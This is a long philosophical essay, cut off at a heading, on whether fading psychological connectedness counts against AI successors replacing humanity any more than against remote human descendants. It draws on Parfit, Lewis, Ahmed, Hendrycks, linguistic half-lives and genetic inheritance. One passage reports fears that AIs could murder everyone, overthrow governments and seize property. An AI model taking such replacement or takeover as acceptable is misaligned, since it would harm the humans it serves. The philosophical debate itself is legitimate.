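# Distant human descendants, AI successors and the fading of psychological connectedness over deep time

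## The argument and the ideas it uses

In the philosophy of personal identity, psychological connectedness means the direct links of memory, intention, belief, desire and character between a mind at one time and a mind at another. These links usually weaken over the years. If humans a million years from now will share almost nothing of our minds, why should the same lack count against artificial minds that take our place?

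Remote descendants here are humans, or beings descended from them by birth, who live about a million years from now. AI successors are artificial minds that come to hold humans' current place in the world. One objection to AI successors is that nothing of us would live on in them. The parity argument is the reply that this would be about as true of remote descendants, so it can't be a reason to reject only AI successors.

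### Connectedness and continuity

The argument depends on a distinction that the British philosopher Derek Parfit drew in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He defined psychological connectedness as the holding of particular direct psychological connections. A woman who remembers this morning's quarrel with her brother has one such connection to herself this morning. A person might have several thousand connections to herself yesterday, or conceivably only one, so connectedness comes in degrees and can fade to nothing.

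Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Parfit (1973) gives an everyday example in *Later selves and moral principles*. Someone can't now remember some earlier day, but on every day in between he remembered the day before, so a chain of memories still connects him to it. In his book, Parfit counts connectedness as strong when there are at least half as many connections as hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people.

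Continuity is transitive. If Monday's self is continuous with Tuesday's, and Tuesday's with Wednesday's, then Monday's is continuous with Wednesday's, and so on for any number of days. Strong connectedness isn't transitive, because a person can be strongly connected from each day to the next for twenty years and still be only very weakly connected to who they were at the start. Since identity has to be transitive, Parfit concluded that strong connectedness could not be what makes someone the same person over time.

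He also came to think that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness and continuity, not identity. These could have any cause, including an artificial one. He imagined dividing into two people, each as close to him psychologically as he himself would be tomorrow. On his view, neither would be him, but his relation to each would contain everything that matters in ordinary survival.

Parfit thought that continuity without connectedness was not enough. A man could stop loving everyone he now loves, and lose the desires that now move him, without any break in continuity, and most people would greatly regret such a change. But Parfit held that continuity matters too, and critics of the parity argument could appeal to this. A chain of parents and children, each generation sharing a good deal with the next, might run unbroken to remote descendants long after every direct link had gone.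 These critics would then have to ask whether a similar chain could run from humans to machines, since birth is not obviously required if continuity can have any cause.

Connectedness can be extended from one person to humanity by adding up the direct links of memory, language, belief, value and character between the people of one period and the people of another. This sum is the connectedness of humanity, and it does not require humanity to have a mind, just as trade between two countries does not require a trader beyond their firms and customers.

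Parfit compared persons with groups. He wrote that a nation's survival just involves continuities, such as those of a people and a political system. After the Norman Conquest it may have been unclear whether the old nation had survived, but someone who knew how far these continuities had weakened would have known all there was to know about the matter. Parfit used the comparison to make our idea of a person less strict, not to argue that groups are persons, and he thought it absurd to treat all of mankind as a single person.

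The extension has limits. Nobody alive remembers living under the Tudors. Generations pass on records, teaching, language and habits, so humanity's "memory" is memory in a looser sense than Parfit's. He also saw that a likeness in form between successive selves and successive generations could not force anyone to treat them as morally equivalent, because one can always point to a difference in content. So the sum measures how much two periods share, but it doesn't yet show that people who share less with us matter less.

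### The parity argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. The proposed ground for disqualifying AI successors is that they lack psychological connectedness to us.
2. Our connectedness to remote descendants also falls close to zero.
3. This does not disqualify remote descendants.
4. So a lack of connectedness does not, on its own, disqualify anyone.
5. Anyone who wants to disqualify AI successors therefore has to find some other defect in them.

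Disqualifying a group here means treating some fact about it as enough to cancel the moral claim that its members' welfare would otherwise have on us. Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3 and a rule of consistency: if a fact disqualifies one group, it disqualifies any other group of which it is equally true. An objector could accept the rule and say that lack of connectedness disqualifies a group only in combination with something else, such as not having human parents. This position is coherent, but the extra condition is then what separates the two groups, and the objector needs to give a reason for thinking it matters.

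Step 2 is partly a forecast, and people dispute it. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts a debate in which a speaker called Katja suggests that our instrumental values change, but that a core beneath them, such as "experiencing happiness", has changed much less. She says an AI could have any values, but humans perhaps could not, because we are a particular kind of biological creature. Another speaker, Robin, replies that the ancients cared little about happiness compared with us, and that anthropology shows that human values are extremely varied. If Katja is right, remote descendants might keep a few links to us that AI successors would not necessarily have. The two groups would then be less alike than the argument assumes.

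Step 3 is a moral judgement, and a determined opponent can reject it. They would then have to say that a lack of connectedness also cancels the claims of humans in the far future, which I suspect most people who dislike the idea of AI successors did not mean to say.

The conclusion that AI successors are "not specially disqualified" doesn't make them acceptable. It means only that one objection fails to single them out, and several others remain. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, reconstructs the economist Robin Hanson's criticism of people who fear AI. As Carlsmith describes them, these people think AIs are likelier than future humans to murder everyone, overthrow the government and violate property rights, and likelier to have values whose pursuit would leave a future worth close to nothing. Hanson denies both claims. A reply to him on the forum LessWrong, under the title *2012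 Robin Hanson comment on intelligence explosion evidence*, argues that humans may differ in values from their ancestors but don't typically have both the capability and the desire to exterminate them. Any of these claims, if true, would supply the defect that step 5 calls for. If welfare depends on experience, the discovery that the machines have no experiences would also supply it.

### Two readings

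The argument gives remote descendants and AI successors equal weight but leaves open how much weight that is. On the discounting reading, both matter less to us because connectedness has faded. Both can still have a full moral claim on the impartial reading, since such claims never depended on connectedness.

A formula from Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, helps to show the difference. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, proposes that an agent should value an outcome by the sum

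S = Σ *c*(*i*) × *w*(*i*),

where *w*(*i*) is the wellbeing of some being *i*, and *c*(*i*) is that being's connectedness to the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. His connectedness is broader than Parfit's. It measures how much of the agent's identity pattern another being carries, and it splits the credit for common features among everyone who has them, so that a private memory counts for more than a language that millions speak. If *c* is 1 for every sentient creature, the sum is the utilitarian's total, and the impartial reading follows. If *c* shrinks with distance, the result is the discounting reading. Hendrycks takes the second course, and adds that no separate discount rate for time is necessary, since information degrades as it passes down a causal chain.

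The two readings require different things of step 2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c* is 0.001 for remote descendants and 0.00001 for AI successors. Both values are close to zero, but the formula still gives the descendants a hundred times the weight for the same wellbeing, which is far from parity. So the discounting reading requires the two values to be about equal, and that is much harder to establish than that both are small. The impartial reading doesn't require this, because *c* no longer appears in it.

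A mixed view is also possible, in which any being whose welfare counts, including a complete stranger, is owed some moral weight, called baseline concern, and connectedness only adds to it. If everyone gets a weight of 1 plus ten times their connectedness, the same invented numbers give the descendants 1.01 and the machines 1.0001. The difference is about one per cent, so small remaining amounts of connectedness hardly disturb the parity between them. Hendrycks mentions a roughly similar weighting, with 1 for everybody and a bonus for the agent, as an approximation to the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that people may favour their own projects.

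Parfit's writings support both readings, though not equally. He held that a person may rationally care less about a day of pain in forty years than about one tomorrow, because connectedness to the later self will be much weaker. He based this discount on weaker connectedness rather than on time itself, and he rejected giving people's welfare less weight merely because it comes later. But his claim was about the special concern people have for their own futures, and it permitted the discount without requiring it. The discounting reading needs the further premise that other people's moral claims on us weaken in the same way.

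There are reasons to doubt that addition. Parfit reports the philosopher John Perry's argument that if personal identity is just physical and psychological continuity, people may have no special reason to prevent their own future pain. They would still have the reason anyone has to prevent a stranger's pain. On Perry's view, that reason remains even when connectedness no longer justifies extra concern, so it can't come from connectedness. In the 1973 essay, Parfit went further and suggested that if the unity of a life is less deep than we suppose, it becomes more plausible that it doesn't matter, in itself, who receives a benefit. The impartial reading fits this better than the discounting reading does.

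Hendrycks draws the opposite conclusion from the same starting point. He objects that impartiality would permit replacing humanity with any population that had more total wellbeing, and that it ignores the special claims of family and friends. The second objection is weaker against the mixed view, which lets us give extra weight to those close to us. The first is more serious, because if strangers' welfare counts in full and machines can have welfare, then enough contented machines could outweigh us. Parity doesn't create this problem, but it rules out one quick way of dismissing it.

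### Where the argument comes from

No published text appears to set out all five steps. The argument here combines separate ideas, and the main one, psychological connectedness that weakens over time, comes from Parfit.

The philosopher Adam Morton, in a post for the Canadian Philosophical Association, comes close to the rest of the argument. He starts from the Parfit-style idea that what should matter to people is whether later people continue them in various ways and further their interests, and he extends it to the whole species and its successors. He accepts that this could mean siding with a rival species against our own descendants. But his test is whether later beings support what we value, so he would not accept step 3 for every kind of descendant. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson claims that AIs are literally our descendants. His case depends on descent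 and inheritance, whereas the parity argument would work even if the machines inherited nothing. In Lantz's account, the speaker called Robin comes nearer to the parity argument when he wonders whether most fear of AI is fear of future change in general.

Of these writers, Hendrycks comes closest to the discounting reading. In an appendix on longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, he describes beings a million years from now as alien to our pattern and calls the people of the deep future "moral strangers". Elsewhere in the paper he argues against replacing humanity with a vast population of generic AIs, partly because they would share almost none of our history, projects or relationships. Together the passages contain most of what steps 1 and 2 require, but neither compares our distant descendants with AIs. He also allows that machines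 could become closely connected to us through shared history, so in his framework an AI successor need not be a stranger.

In the cases that follow, the thousand-year life and the humans living a million years from now test step 2. The buried radioactive waste and the choice between a stranger and a descendant test step 3. The descendants who reject our values test step 4, and the AI successors of this century test steps 1 and 5.

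## One person who lives for a thousand years

In the Book of Genesis, Methuselah lives for 969 years. The American philosopher David Lewis used him as an example in "Survival and Identity" (1976) because an ordinary life is too short for psychological connectedness to run out. Lewis's Methuselah gradually forgets his early years, and his opinions, character and ambitions change until the old man shares almost nothing with the young one. His loss of connectedness is as large as the parity argument assumes for remote descendants, but without the complications of birth, death and ancestry.

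Lewis wanted to keep the common-sense claim that identity is what matters in survival, and also to claim that what matters is mental continuity and connectedness, which he called the R-relation. He could keep both claims only if identity and the R-relation always went together. A course handout, *Lewis* (2001), explains how he tried to secure this. He called a person at a particular time, such as you on Tuesday, a stage, and defined a person as a set of stages that are all R-related to one another and to which no further stage could be added. He also took connectedness to be necessary for the R-relation, so Methuselah's first and last stages can't belong to one person. Parfit's 1976 reply, *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, quotes Lewis's conclusion that Methuselah literally becomes someone else after about a century and a half.

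Suppose, with Lewis, that stages more than 137 years apart are not R-related. Then, oddly, every 137-year stretch of Methuselah's life is one complete person, and these stretches overlap. When he sits alone in his room on his 300th birthday, the room contains a person who began at 163 and is about to end, another who is just beginning and will last until 437, and any number in between. Lewis replied that we can still get a count of one by counting the stages in the room instead of the persons. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) argues that this way of counting can't save the view.

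On Parfit's simpler view, Methuselah is one man who lives for 969 years and loses nearly all connectedness to his youth, because his life has no break in continuity. "He will be a different person" usually means only that he will have changed a great deal. "It will no longer be him" is a stronger claim, which Parfit thought would be true only if continuity were broken. But Parfit also held that identity isn't what matters, so the fact that the old man is still Methuselah doesn't determine how much the young one should care about him.

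### Successive selves

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagined people who have everlasting bodies and never reproduce. The direct psychological links that make each of them distinctive last only about 500 years. They are immortal in one sense, since their psychological continuity never ends. But the word "I" has lost much of its use, because when one of them mentions that he once explored the Himalayas, his listeners can't assume that he remembers it or that he was anything like his present self when he did it.

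Parfit suggested that such people could use "I" for the parts of their lives to which they now have the strongest connections, and "an earlier self" for the rest. The speaker decides where to draw the line and can move it on different occasions. Parfit thought that people with ordinary lifespans sometimes talk like this already. He quoted a novel in which a wife has waited fourteen years for her husband and dreads that a stranger with his name will come home.

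Parfit warned against taking the phrase "successive selves" too literally. Successive selves are like Anglo-Saxon, medieval and Tudor England, which are periods in the history of one country. The phrase also suits only lives that contain a sharp change. Methuselah's psychological connections fade smoothly, and for a life like his, he said, we have to talk directly about degrees of connectedness.

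### How the links run out

To illustrate degrees of connectedness with an invented rate of loss, suppose that the links Methuselah could have to a given day halve in number every 20 years. The share left after *t* years is then (1/2)^(*t*/20).

| Time elapsed | Share of links left (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| 1 day | over 99.99% |
| 1 month | 99.7% |
| 20 years | 50% |
| 40 years | 25% |
| 100 years | about 3% |
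| 969 years | about 3 in 10^15 |

If Methuselah starts with 5,000 links, in line with Parfit's "several thousand", the expected number left drops below one after about 250 years. He will therefore probably lose every link to his youth long before he dies.

Parfit's threshold for strong connectedness is half the links that hold over an ordinary day. Methuselah easily passes it from each day to the next, and at the invented rate he also passes it over 19 years, with 52% of the links left. So at 39 he is strongly connected to himself at 20, and at 58 he is strongly connected to himself at 39. But the losses compound, and only 27% of the links remain between 20 and 58. That is well under the threshold, so strong connectedness is not transitive.

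Continuity requires only that each step in the chain be strong. Methuselah's life contains about 354,000 days, and each keeps over 99.99% of the links to the day before, so continuity still holds from his first day to his last.

The rate is a guess, and it may be too slow. Parfit said that he was not strongly connected to himself twenty years earlier, which means that he had lost more than half his links in that time. The assumption that all links fade at a single rate is more doubtful. Suppose that nine-tenths of the links halve every 20 years, while the other tenth, perhaps the deepest traits of character, halve only every 500. After 969 years about 2.6% of the links would remain, roughly ten trillion times as many as under the single rate. Over very long periods the result depends almost entirely on the most durable links, so the average rate of loss is a poor guide to it. A few links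 that hardly fade would be enough to keep connectedness from fading to nothing.

### Caring less about a distant self

Most accounts of self-interest require a rational person to care equally about every part of their future. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that his feelings a year from now should matter as much to him as his feelings in the next minute, if he could forecast them equally well. Parfit's discount for weaker connectedness conflicts with this requirement. He argued that connectedness is one of only two reasons for special concern about one's own future, and that it can't be irrational to care less when one of those reasons is weaker.

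He gave no formula for this discount, but he said it would hardly apply over the coming months, since our links to ourselves next month are almost as close as our links to ourselves tomorrow. He thought it could be considerable over forty years. If concern matched the shares in the table, a day of pain next month would count for 99.7% as much as the same pain today, and a day of pain in forty years would count for a quarter as much.

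Parfit first defended this with the general principle that it is not irrational to think an important relation matters less when it holds to a lesser degree. The philosopher Shelly Kagan pointed out that this argument is circular, because an opponent can say that connectedness is an exception to the principle. Parfit gave up the principle and relied on examples. People reasonably treat friendship, indebtedness and kinship as mattering less when they hold to a lesser degree, and he saw no good reason to treat connectedness differently.

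The opponent Parfit had in mind would grant that a very great loss of connectedness could justify caring less about one's future, and would object only that losses so great don't occur in ordinary lives. Methuselah's loss is very great, so even this opponent would let him care less about himself at 969. Parfit's claim is therefore easier to defend for a life of a thousand years than for one of eighty.

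The discount is optional, and Parfit did not think it excused people who ruin their own old age. He discussed a boy who starts smoking, knowing but hardly caring that it may give him a painful death fifty years later. If the boy's concern has faded along with his connectedness to the old man he will become, we may be unable to call him irrational. Parfit concluded that we should call the act morally wrong instead. He wrote that future selves, like future generations, have no vote, and that we ought not to do to them what it would be wrong to do to other people.

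So a young Methuselah who accepts agony at 900 in exchange for a century of pleasure may be rational, but he wrongs the old man he will become as he would wrong a stranger. His special concern for his later self has faded, but he still owes that man the concern he owes anyone. This counts against the discounting reading. Parfit allowed a discount for lost connectedness in this case, but he compared the neglected self to future generations in order to protect it.

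In *Never forget where you came from*, a set of lecture slides on Parfit, Moore and Gottlieb note that we are also related to other future people in ways that resemble the R-relation, through shared memory and feeling. If our connection to our later selves weakens gradually, and we are never wholly unconnected to other people, then the distinction between our later selves and other people is less sharp than we assumed. Moore and Gottlieb conclude that we should care more about other people than we normally do.

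### Preferences that can be exploited

The philosopher Arif Ahmed argues in *Rationality and Future Discounting* (2018) that even the optional discount is probably irrational, because someone who adopts it can be led into trades that leave them worse off. His argument applies to any discount under which the value lost to a delay depends on how far away the delay is, not only on how long it lasts.

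He illustrates this with a woman named Alice, who expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. She treats well-being after a one-day delay as worth only 20% as much if the delay begins tomorrow, but 80% as much if it begins the day after tomorrow.

- On Monday someone offers her 30 extra units on Thursday for 20 of Wednesday's. Wednesday is still two days off, so she values the 30 units at 24 of Wednesday's and accepts. She now expects 40 and 90.
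- On Tuesday someone offers her 10 extra units on Wednesday for 40 of Thursday's. Wednesday is now tomorrow, so she values the 40 units at only 8 of Wednesday's and accepts again. She ends up with 50 and 50.

Alice has lost ten units on each of these days and gained nothing on any other, though each trade looked good to her when she made it. Ahmed adds that she would accept both trades even if she knew in advance that they would be offered.

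Discounting by connectedness produces preferences like these whenever some links fade faster than others. Ahmed compares a mind to a lump of metal that is half polonium, which decays quickly, and half uranium, which decays slowly. The lump loses atoms fast at first, then more slowly once nearly all the surviving atoms are uranium. In his example, memories and character traits start with equal weight, and each day half the remaining memories but only a fifth of the remaining traits disappear. Postponing a benefit from tomorrow to the day after then leaves 68% of its value, while postponing it from the second day to the third leaves 72%.

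Over a thousand years the effect becomes much larger. With the mixed rates from before, where a tenth of the links halve every 500 years, the young Methuselah would value a benefit in 420 years at about 97% of the same benefit in 400 years. Four centuries later, if he discounts in the same way, he will value a benefit 20 years off at only 55% of the same benefit that day. Both he and anyone who wants to trade with him can predict this change of mind from the start.

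If every link faded at the same rate, how much a delay matters would depend only on its length, and the problem would disappear. Parfit could avoid the problem by assuming a single half-life, as the table does. But memories of breakfast plainly don't last as long as a fear of heights, and Ahmed says that restricting the defence to minds whose links all fade at the same rate would be a serious retreat.

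Ahmed considers two other ways to avoid the reversals. First, Alice might become more patient as she gets older, at exactly the rate needed to cancel them. Ahmed answers that it is hard to see why the length of her past life should affect how much she cares about next week, and that neither connectedness nor continuity would explain the change. Second, she might not know how fast her various links fade, and simply assume one overall rate. Ahmed replies that Parfit was describing what people may rationally do, so Parfit's account should also hold for people who know more about themselves. For the reversals to arise, Alice needs to know only that some of her links outlast others.

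Giving some weight to continuity doesn't help either. In Ahmed's model, continuity acts as an extra link that never fades, which makes the mixture of rates more uneven. He also tries weighting each future day by Alice's confidence that continuity will last until then. This avoids the exploitation, but it justifies only the undisputed discount for uncertainty about survival.

Ahmed claims only that exploitable preferences are plausibly irrational. A defender of Parfit could answer that Monday's Alice and Tuesday's Alice have partly different concerns, and that two people with different concerns can also make trades that lead to a result both regret, without either being irrational. This reply has some force, but it treats the two Alices almost as strangers after a single night, when on Parfit's account they have lost hardly any connectedness. Ahmed says that the objection applies to any collection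 of links that fade at different speeds, not just those within a single life, so a version of the discounting reading that weights future generations by their links to us would face the same problem.

### Whether continuity is enough

An opponent of the parity argument could appeal to continuity instead of connectedness. Methuselah at 969 still has unbroken continuity with his youth. If remote descendants have such continuity with us and AI successors would not, the two groups differ after all.

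Parfit isn't quite consistent about whether connectedness or continuity matters more. When he first defines them, he calls connectedness more important "both in theory and in practice". Almost a hundred pages later, he says he knows of no argument for ranking one above the other. He then assumes that neither matters more, adding that this doesn't mean they matter exactly equally. The later passage is the better guide to his view because he weighs the two there.

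He is more certain that continuity alone is not enough, and he uses memory as another example. Suppose you learn that in two days' time your only memories of past experiences will be of what you do tomorrow. Continuity of memory would survive, because on each day you would remember the day before. Most people would still deeply regret losing all their other memories. The example refutes the claim that only continuity matters, but it doesn't settle how much continuity matters without connectedness.

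Another of Parfit's imaginary cases is closer to humanity's situation. Some people reproduce by splitting in two, like amoebas, and each half inherits the mind of the person who split. Eve is the first of them, and Quinquagesima is the fiftieth person down the tree. An unbroken chain of overlapping links joins them, but Quinquagesima has none of the memories, aims or traits that set Eve apart from the others. She still shares some things with Eve that were passed down to her, such as the ability to speak and to swim, and the knowledge that her people reproduce by splitting. When Parfit says that connectedness has gone, he means that the distinctive connections have gone, and much of what everyone inherits in common can remain.

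Human children don't inherit their parents' memories, so a single line of descent would fail Parfit's threshold at the first birth. But humanity today is strongly connected to humanity tomorrow, because nearly everyone alive today will be alive tomorrow with nearly all their psychological links intact. A chain of these daily connections could reach remote descendants.

What this does for the opponent depends on which relation matters:

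- If only connectedness matters, the chain is irrelevant. Remote descendants are in the same position as Methuselah at 969, and the second step of the parity argument stands.
- If only continuity matters, remote descendants have all of what matters, and a lack of connectedness was never a reason to reject anyone. The objection to AI successors would have to be that they break the chain.
- If both matter, distance reduces what remote descendants have but never to zero. Give each relation half the weight, as an illustration. Methuselah at 969 then gets a weight of about 0.5, and so do remote descendants, while beings outside the chain get almost nothing.

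The last result would rule out parity on the discounting reading unless AI successors also continued the chain. Whether they did would depend on how they came to replace us. The result makes no difference to the impartial reading.

There is reason to doubt that continuity alone can matter so much. Parfit discusses a similar relation, being someone's relative. If the relatives of his relatives are always his relatives, then the birds outside his window are as much his relatives as his children are, since they all share a distant ancestor. He calls this true but superficial. If he left his money to his relatives, with the largest shares for his children, neither his cousins nor the birds could demand equal shares on the ground that they were equally related to him.

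Psychological continuity can reach across 969 years because it does not depend on how much has been lost along the way. It therefore connects the young Methuselah to himself at 969 as fully as to himself tomorrow. Parfit also imagined people who fuse in pairs every autumn and divide every spring. Everyone alive before a certain date could be continuous with everyone alive after some later date, and he thought that words for such wide relations would be too broad to be of much use. Human ancestry has a somewhat similar structure, since each child combines two family lines.

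An unbroken chain also puts no limit on what the person or descendant at the end of it is like. Small daily changes could turn a gentle young Methuselah into a cruel old one without breaking continuity. An opponent who accepts remote descendants because of the chain has to accept them whatever they have become.

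## Humans a million years from now

A million years is about a thousand times Methuselah's lifespan, or 40,000 generations of 25 years each. According to an essay in The Conversation, *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, and a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. Our descendants a million years from now will therefore be more than three times as distant from us in time as the first modern humans are. If those descendants still belong to our species, *Homo sapiens* will have outlasted the typical mammal species by about 300,000 years.

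The second step of the parity argument is that our connectedness to these people falls close to zero. Parfit's list of direct connections covers memories, intentions that are later carried out, and any belief, desire or other psychological feature that persists. These connections fade at very different speeds, and DNA, one of the longest-lasting ties between generations, isn't on his list.

### Memory and records

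Memories of experiences will disappear first. Hardly anyone lives past 110, so unless lives become much longer, almost nobody in the middle of the next century will remember anything that happened this year. Intentions don't last much longer, because the person who forms an intention is normally the one who carries it out. Groups sometimes carry out the plans of the dead. Cologne Cathedral, for example, was finished 632 years after work on it began. But such cases are rare, and 632 years is less than a thousandth of a million years.

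After that, people can know about our time only from records and from what others tell them. Parfit uses an imagined climbing accident to explain why this isn't memory. His companion shouts something just before Parfit falls and is knocked unconscious, and later tells him what it was. Years afterwards, Parfit seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but people knocked unconscious in this way never remember their last few experiences beforehand, so his apparent memory must come from the companion's report and isn't memory in the ordinary sense.

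Parfit also defined wider senses of memory, in which an apparent memory of an experience can have any reliable cause, or any cause at all. A machine that used a recording of our brains to give someone apparent memories of our experiences might create a link in these senses. Ordinary records don't produce apparent memories. Readers of Samuel Pepys's diary learn that he buried his cheese to save it from the Great Fire of London, but they don't seem to remember burying it.

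The diary gives its readers a belief, and beliefs are on Parfit's list, so records can carry some psychological links. If remote descendants believe that the Earth orbits the Sun because a chain of books and teachers reaches back to us, one of our beliefs has persisted. Descendants who lost the idea and rediscovered it would merely agree with us.

### Language

Words disappear at rates that researchers have estimated. *Linguistic evidence supports date for Homeric epics* gives the example of the Old English *hund*, which "dog" has largely replaced, leaving "hound" for particular breeds and for hunting dogs. The evolutionary biologist Mark Pagel studies how long such replacements take. In Pagel (2025), *Correction*, an amendment to a paper on number words, he gives average half-lives for basic vocabulary in three language families:

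| Language family | Basic meanings studied | Average half-life of a word |
|---|---|---|
| Indo-European | 200 | 3,465 years |
| Bantu | 102 | 3,150 years |
| Austronesian | 154 | 1,980 years |

After one half-life, there is a 50% chance that an unrelated word has replaced the original word for a meaning. At the average Indo-European replacement rate, a word has about a 14% chance of lasting 10,000 years and about a 1 in 10^87 chance of lasting a million.

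A few words last far longer than average. Pagel, Atkinson and Meade (2007) point out in *Frequency of word-use predicts rates of lexical evolution throughout Indo-European history* that Greek, German and French speakers use three quite different words for a tail, but their words for "two" are all related. The slowest-changing Indo-European words, including those for "two", "three", "five" and "who", have an estimated half-life of 147,000 years. At that rate, each would have a little under a 1% chance of lasting a million years.

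That estimate extends far beyond the evidence. *Darwinian perspectives on the evolution of human languages* traces the Indo-European words for "two" and "three" back perhaps 7,500 years. It also reports signs of about 20 "ultra-conserved" words that are older still. According to a newspaper summary quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio (2013), the traditional view is that no word survives more than 8,000 to 9,000 years, but Pagel and his co-authors believe that a few, such as "mother" and "not", have lasted more than 15,000. Even if they are right, that is only 1.5% of a million years.

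To survive in this sense, a word only needs to have a descendant, and people who use the descendant might not recognise the original. The meaning can also change. *The counting principle makes number words unique* notes that the English "nice" corresponds to a Latin word for "not knowing".

Knowing a particular language is a psychological feature, so losing our languages reduces connectedness. The general ability to learn a language is a separate feature and could last much longer.

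### Warnings for readers 10,000 years away

The United States has had to plan for readers who may share none of our languages. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant stores radioactive waste from nuclear weapons production more than 650 metres underground in the salt beds of New Mexico. The regulations cover 10,000 years and require permanent markers to warn people who might dig or drill there without knowing about the waste.

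*Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth et al., 1993) presents marker designs from two panels of experts. One panel included an anthropologist and an astronomer who searches for extraterrestrial intelligence (Sandia National Laboratories, *Excerpts from Expert Judgement on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion*). Trauth's summary of the study lists the principles the panels settled on. Messages should be truthful and combine languages, pictographs and scientific diagrams at several levels of complexity. The materials should have little recycling value, presumably so that people don't remove the markers.

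Planners of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant asked four expert teams what kinds of society might live near the site 10,000 years from now, which is only 1% of a million years. Trauth, *Expert judgement on inadvertent human intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant*, justifies relying on judgement on the grounds that no experiment, observation or model could settle the question. The Environmental Protection Agency also would not let the planners assume that markers and records could eliminate the chance of accidental intrusion over that period.

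But the planners expected some links to survive. They prepared for readers who had lost our languages but still wanted to avoid harm, and they assumed that people who understood what was buried at WIPP, and how dangerous it was, would leave it alone.

### Genetic descent

The genetic tie between a person and any one descendant can vanish quickly. The geneticist Graham Coop explains why in *How much of your genome do you inherit from a particular ancestor?* (2013), a post on his blog, gcbias. Parents pass on DNA in large chunks, and the number of chunks grows much more slowly with each generation back than the number of ancestors. Nine generations back, the DNA you received from your mother comes in about 286 chunks spread over 256 ancestors on her side, and some of those ancestors, by chance, contribute none.

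Agranat-Tamir, Mooney and Rosenberg (2024), in *Counting the genetic ancestors from source populations*, turn Coop's method into a formula. The chance that an ancestor *k* generations back left any DNA in you, through one line of descent, is

*p*(*k*) = 1 − exp(−[22 + 33(*k* − 1)] / 2^(*k* − 1)), for *k* of 2 or more.

The 22 is the number of chromosomes, excluding the sex chromosomes, and the 33 is the average number of chunks that each further generation adds. Dividing by 2^(*k* − 1), the number of ancestors on one parent's side, gives the average number of chunks per ancestor. The rest of the formula converts this average into the chance of inheriting at least one chunk from a given ancestor.

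The chance that someone descended from an ancestor by a single line carries any of that ancestor's genes is 86% after eight generations (about 200 years) and 1.6% after sixteen. Agranat-Tamir and colleagues use these figures to check an older remark that a descendant of Robert Burns, born in 1759, probably carries some of his genes, while someone descended from Shakespeare by a single line probably carries none. After forty generations (a thousand years), the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 400 million.

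The formula follows a single line of descent, but a remote ancestor is connected to each descendant through an enormous number of lines, so we can't extend this result to 40,000 generations and conclude that our DNA will disappear. Gravel and Steel (2014), in *The existence and abundance of ghost ancestors in biparental populations*, simulated whole populations of constant size with random mating. In such populations, about 80% of people eventually become ancestors of everyone, and the other 20% end up with no descendants. In a simulated population of 2,500, after 2,500 generations, only 1.8% of the founders were "super-ghosts", meaning ancestors of everyone alive who have left no DNA in anyone.

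Over unlimited time, chance leaves each position in the genome with DNA from just one ancestor, and Gravel and Steel prove that in a large population nearly everyone then contributes none. Even so, if nobody engineers or adds to the human genome, all the DNA of remote descendants will come from people alive today, apart from mutations. Some human DNA has already lasted on this scale. In gcbias' *Where did your genetic ancestors come from?* (2017), Coop writes that the two copies of a chromosome he got from his mother and father last shared a common ancestor more than half a million years ago.

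So genetic descent from humanity as a whole might hardly fade at all. But DNA is a physical link, and Parfit treats physical continuity separately from psychological continuity. His 1973 essay sets bodies aside as "morally trivial". About 2% of Coop's genome comes from Neanderthals whom our ancestors met some 60,000 years ago, but that DNA gives him none of their memories, beliefs or plans. Genes matter to connectedness only when they help to pass on a psychological trait.

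### Values and evolved traits

Values count as psychological on Parfit's list because they consist largely of desires, beliefs and traits of character. A way of life counts only through the habits and attitudes that go with it. No one can estimate half-lives for values, as Pagel does for words, because people can't agree on when one value has replaced another. Twelve thousand years ago nearly everyone lived by hunting and gathering, and few people today live by whatever those hunter-gatherers valued about that life. But Jews have kept the Sabbath for well over two thousand years, with the help of texts and institutions. A value can therefore last for thousands of years, but we can infer little from this about whether one could last for hundreds of thousands.

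Evolved traits are much more durable. Rats, dogs and humans all feel pain, become attached to their young or their companions, and play, although their lineages separated more than 60 million years ago. The simplest explanation is that a common ancestor had at least the beginnings of these traits and natural selection has preserved them since. If so, they have already lasted more than sixty times as long as the million years considered here. If only ordinary evolution changes our remote descendants, they will probably still hurt when injured, grieve for people they love, and play as children.

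This evidence favours Katja, the speaker in Lantz's debate who thinks that a core of human values has changed little. It doesn't fully support her view, because people who all feel pain and attachment can still have very different values. For example, two peoples can both love their children but disagree about whether those children may own slaves.

### A model with a permanent share

The different speeds suggest a simple model. Suppose that a share *f* of our psychological links never fades, and that the rest halve in number every *h* years. If connectedness today is 1, then after *t* years it is

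*C*(*t*) = *f* + (1 − *f*) × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

The following figures are only illustrative. They are based on a half-life of 1,000 years, somewhat shorter than that of basic vocabulary, and three guesses for the permanent share.

| Years from now | *f* = 0 | *f* = 1% | *f* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 50.5% | 60% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 20.1% |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 10^30 | 1% | 20% |
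| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10^301 | 1% | 20% |

By the year 10,000 the fading links are almost gone, and after that connectedness is practically equal to *f*. The exact half-life, *h*, hardly matters either. It would have to be about 150,000 years for the fading links to contribute even 1% after a million years, which is slightly more than the estimated half-life of the most durable Indo-European words. A 10% contribution would require a half-life of about 300,000 years, the present age of our species.

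"Never fades" is stricter than necessary. A trait with a half-life of ten million years would keep 93% of its strength after one million, so for this purpose it belongs in *f*. We then need to know how many psychological links last that long, and evolved traits are the main candidates.

The model also treats *f* as a fixed fact about humanity. People may be able to change it in either direction.

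### What could keep the share high

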